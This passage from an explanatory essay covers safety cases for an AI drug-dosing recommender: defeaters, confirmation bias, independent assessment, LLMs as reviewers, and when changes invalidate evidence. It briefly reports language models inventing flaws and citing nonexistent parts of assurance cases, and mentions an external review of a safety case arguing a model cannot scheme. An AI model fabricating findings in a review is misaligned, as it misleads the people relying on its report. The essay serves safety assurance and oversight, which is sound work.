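The third defeater is that the checker shares the model's blind spot, such as the misread date in the previous section. Catching planted errors can't rule this out, but catching every error in a large random sample of real ones would be good evidence against it. If the developer has neither this evidence nor a checker of a different kind, the assessor should refuse approval. A restriction would not help, because nobody knows which patients an undiscovered blind spot affects. The rule engine proposed in reply to the first defeater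 would also help, provided it gets the dates directly from the laboratory in an unambiguous format.

If the developer answers all three defeaters and the assumptions hold, the assessor can approve this version of the system for these wards for a limited time. Srivastava would also let the assessor pass the decision to a higher authority, and would not allow normal deployment while a claim about a severe hazard is unresolved. Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

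### The danger of confirmation bias

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and people who start with a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that AI developers may reason this way about their own products. An earlier example is the safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

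Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, and they address it largely with defeaters. They also recommend writing a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes building the argument on hazard analyses, because engineers carry these out to find dangers rather than to prove safety. For the recommender, someone would list the ways a patient could bleed before anyone drafted the safety argument.

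These remedies are sensible, but developers can still leave out defeaters they don't know how to refute. Someone with no stake in approval should therefore look for defeaters too.

### Who should assess the case

Srivastava distinguishes four levels of independence. The evidence can come from the team that built the system, a separate team under the same management, a department with its own reporting line, or an outsider with no commercial stake in the result. For severe hazards, Srivastava would not accept evidence from the development team alone, and would have approval come from someone other than the evaluators. Independent evidence can still be wrong, and outsiders usually know less about the system.

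Six outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and criticised the other's findings. The team also looked for historical counterexamples to one of the main premises and developed countercases.

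*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports basic gaps in the description of the system. For example, the reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also its tools and long-term memory. They had little contact with the company and no access to any unpublished hazard analysis, so they couldn't always tell whether something was missing from the safety work or only from the published document. A hospital should require the recommender's developer to give an assessor the hazard analysis, the prompt, the logs and the exact model version. The paper also recommends asking how long a safety case is meant to remain valid.

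### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing hundreds of pages by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Yu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and 2025 write 960 reviews of four assurance cases. One of the cases, for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, contained no evidence for the claim that "overinfusion" had been dealt with, and DeepSeek-R1 found the gap.

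However, the models also invented problems and sometimes cited nonexistent parts of a case. In nine of 12 comparisons, their ratings agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. The researchers had no complete list of the real flaws, so the study can't show how many the models missed.

Experts disagree too. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) examined two experts' ratings of AI-generated defeaters for a cruise control system and for CERN's particle accelerator. The experts agreed on whether the cruise control defeaters gave a good reason for doubt in 42 of 75 cases (56%). Chance alone would produce about 57% agreement, because both experts gave most of these defeaters the top score. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on ratings that the experts shared, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means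 perfect classification. The program may rate defeaters more consistently than people do, but its score measures agreement with expert opinion, not whether the defeaters would reveal real dangers.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA and concluded that none had demonstrated that LLMs are effective for this work. Some tests used published examples that the models may have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing LLMs with a simpler method, such as giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters. Newer models will probably do better, but they may share blind spots with the system under review. For now, a hospital can use a model to suggest extra defeaters, but shouldn't treat an empty list as evidence of safety.

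A language model can also write the safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system, but may no longer be. They propose assessing whether the person who approves a system can explain, predict and challenge its behaviour. For example, a hospital could ask its medical director what the recommender does when the laboratory database fails. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

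### What lapses after a change

A safety case can become invalid without anything going visibly wrong, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes. For the recommender with the added rule engine, these changes would affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rate, faithfulness tests and the checker's catch rate | The solver's proof about the rule engine |
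| Edited prompt | The same tests, until the developer reruns them | The same proof |
| New laboratory data source | Tests of how the system reads kidney results | Tests of how it finds the diagnosis |
| Move to a kidney ward | The overall error rate | Faithfulness tests, if they included similar patients |
| New drug label | The answer key and the proof | Tests of how the system finds values in a chart |

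The checker's measured catch rate is no longer valid when the recommender's model changes, even if the checker stays the same, because the new model may make different errors. A new laboratory may report creatinine in micromoles per litre, so the woman's 1.8 mg/dL would arrive as 159.

Srivastava proposes listing which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. By default, a major model update would invalidate evidence that depends critically on the model, require a retest where the dependence is weaker, and require only a review where it is slight. If nobody has listed the dependencies, anything more than a tiny change requires a retest. These rules don't cover the combined effect of many tiny changes, so a hospital should also set a limit on those. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that links each test result to the exact model or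 dataset by its hash, and blocks a release that fails the safety policy.

Good boundaries between components reduce retesting. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a component update may need only local checks if the component still meets its interface contract. In the split design, a hospital that replaces the language model has to retest how accurately the new model finds the three values it passes to the rule engine, but the proof about the rule engine still holds.

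Developers can also compare the old and new versions directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this comparison in a template for systems that keep changing. A lower overall error rate can hide new errors in one group of patients. Suppose the old model made 10 dangerous errors in 1,700 charts and the new one makes six. If four of those six are overdoses for patients with weak kidneys, whom the old model handled correctly, the new model is worse for those patients.

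### Changes approved in advance

Makers can submit a plan for future updates to the FDA, called a predetermined change control plan, that describes the intended changes, how they will be tested and introduced, and their expected benefits and risks. A plan for the recommender might allow retraining on new styles of doctors' notes if the updated model makes at most 10 dangerous errors in 1,700 fresh charts. The charts must be fresh because a maker who keeps retesting on the same ones may eventually pass by luck. Extending the system to children would change its intended use and fall outside the plan. The plan also doesn't help if an outside provider can replace the model without telling the maker.

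EASA is more cautious about systems that change by themselves. It told Halldale that its proposed bar on learning during operation applies "at this stage", and that organisations will have to define performance indicators and monitor systems in service. The bar makes sense, because a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one that engineers tested. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a system may adapt to new conditions but no longer be safe. For example, a driving model could learn to handle snow and become worse at detecting cyclists.

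### When to reopen the case

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats evidence from the field as the main reason to revise an automated vehicle's safety argument, along with new laws, standards and safety mechanisms. It also insists that the argument must never be invalid while the system is in use. A hospital therefore needs to decide in advance which signals reopen the case and what happens to patients in the meantime. For the recommender, the list might include:

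| Signal | What it calls into question | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous dose reaches a patient | The top claim | Suspend the system and review the case |
| The safety monitor blocks 60 orders in a month instead of the usual 40 | The recommender's error rate, or the mix of patients | Examine the blocked orders |
| The monitor blocks only 10 | The monitor itself | Test it with planted overdoses |
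| The share of patients with a clearance below 30 rises from 2% to 5% | The choice of test charts | Retest on more of these patients |
| Pharmacists can't keep up with their reviews | Any claim that relies on human review | Send fewer orders through the system |

If the monthly number of blocked orders averages 40 and varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about 6. A month with 60 would be more than three standard deviations above the average, and a month with 10 would be almost five below.

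Dangerous doses are too rare to serve as the only signal. At 20 orders a day, a system that exactly met the target would let one through about every 500 days. A single case doesn't disprove the top claim, though the hospital should still investigate it. Two in the same month would be strong evidence that the claim is false, because a system that met the target would let that happen only about once in 600 months. Near misses are more frequent and can reveal a problem sooner, as Waymo's entries into closed work zones did before anyone was hurt.

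While the case is open, the hospital can narrow the system's use, have a pharmacist calculate every dose, or return to the previous version. Returning is safe only if the evidence for that version still holds. If the drug label has changed since the hospital last used it, that version's rules may be wrong too.
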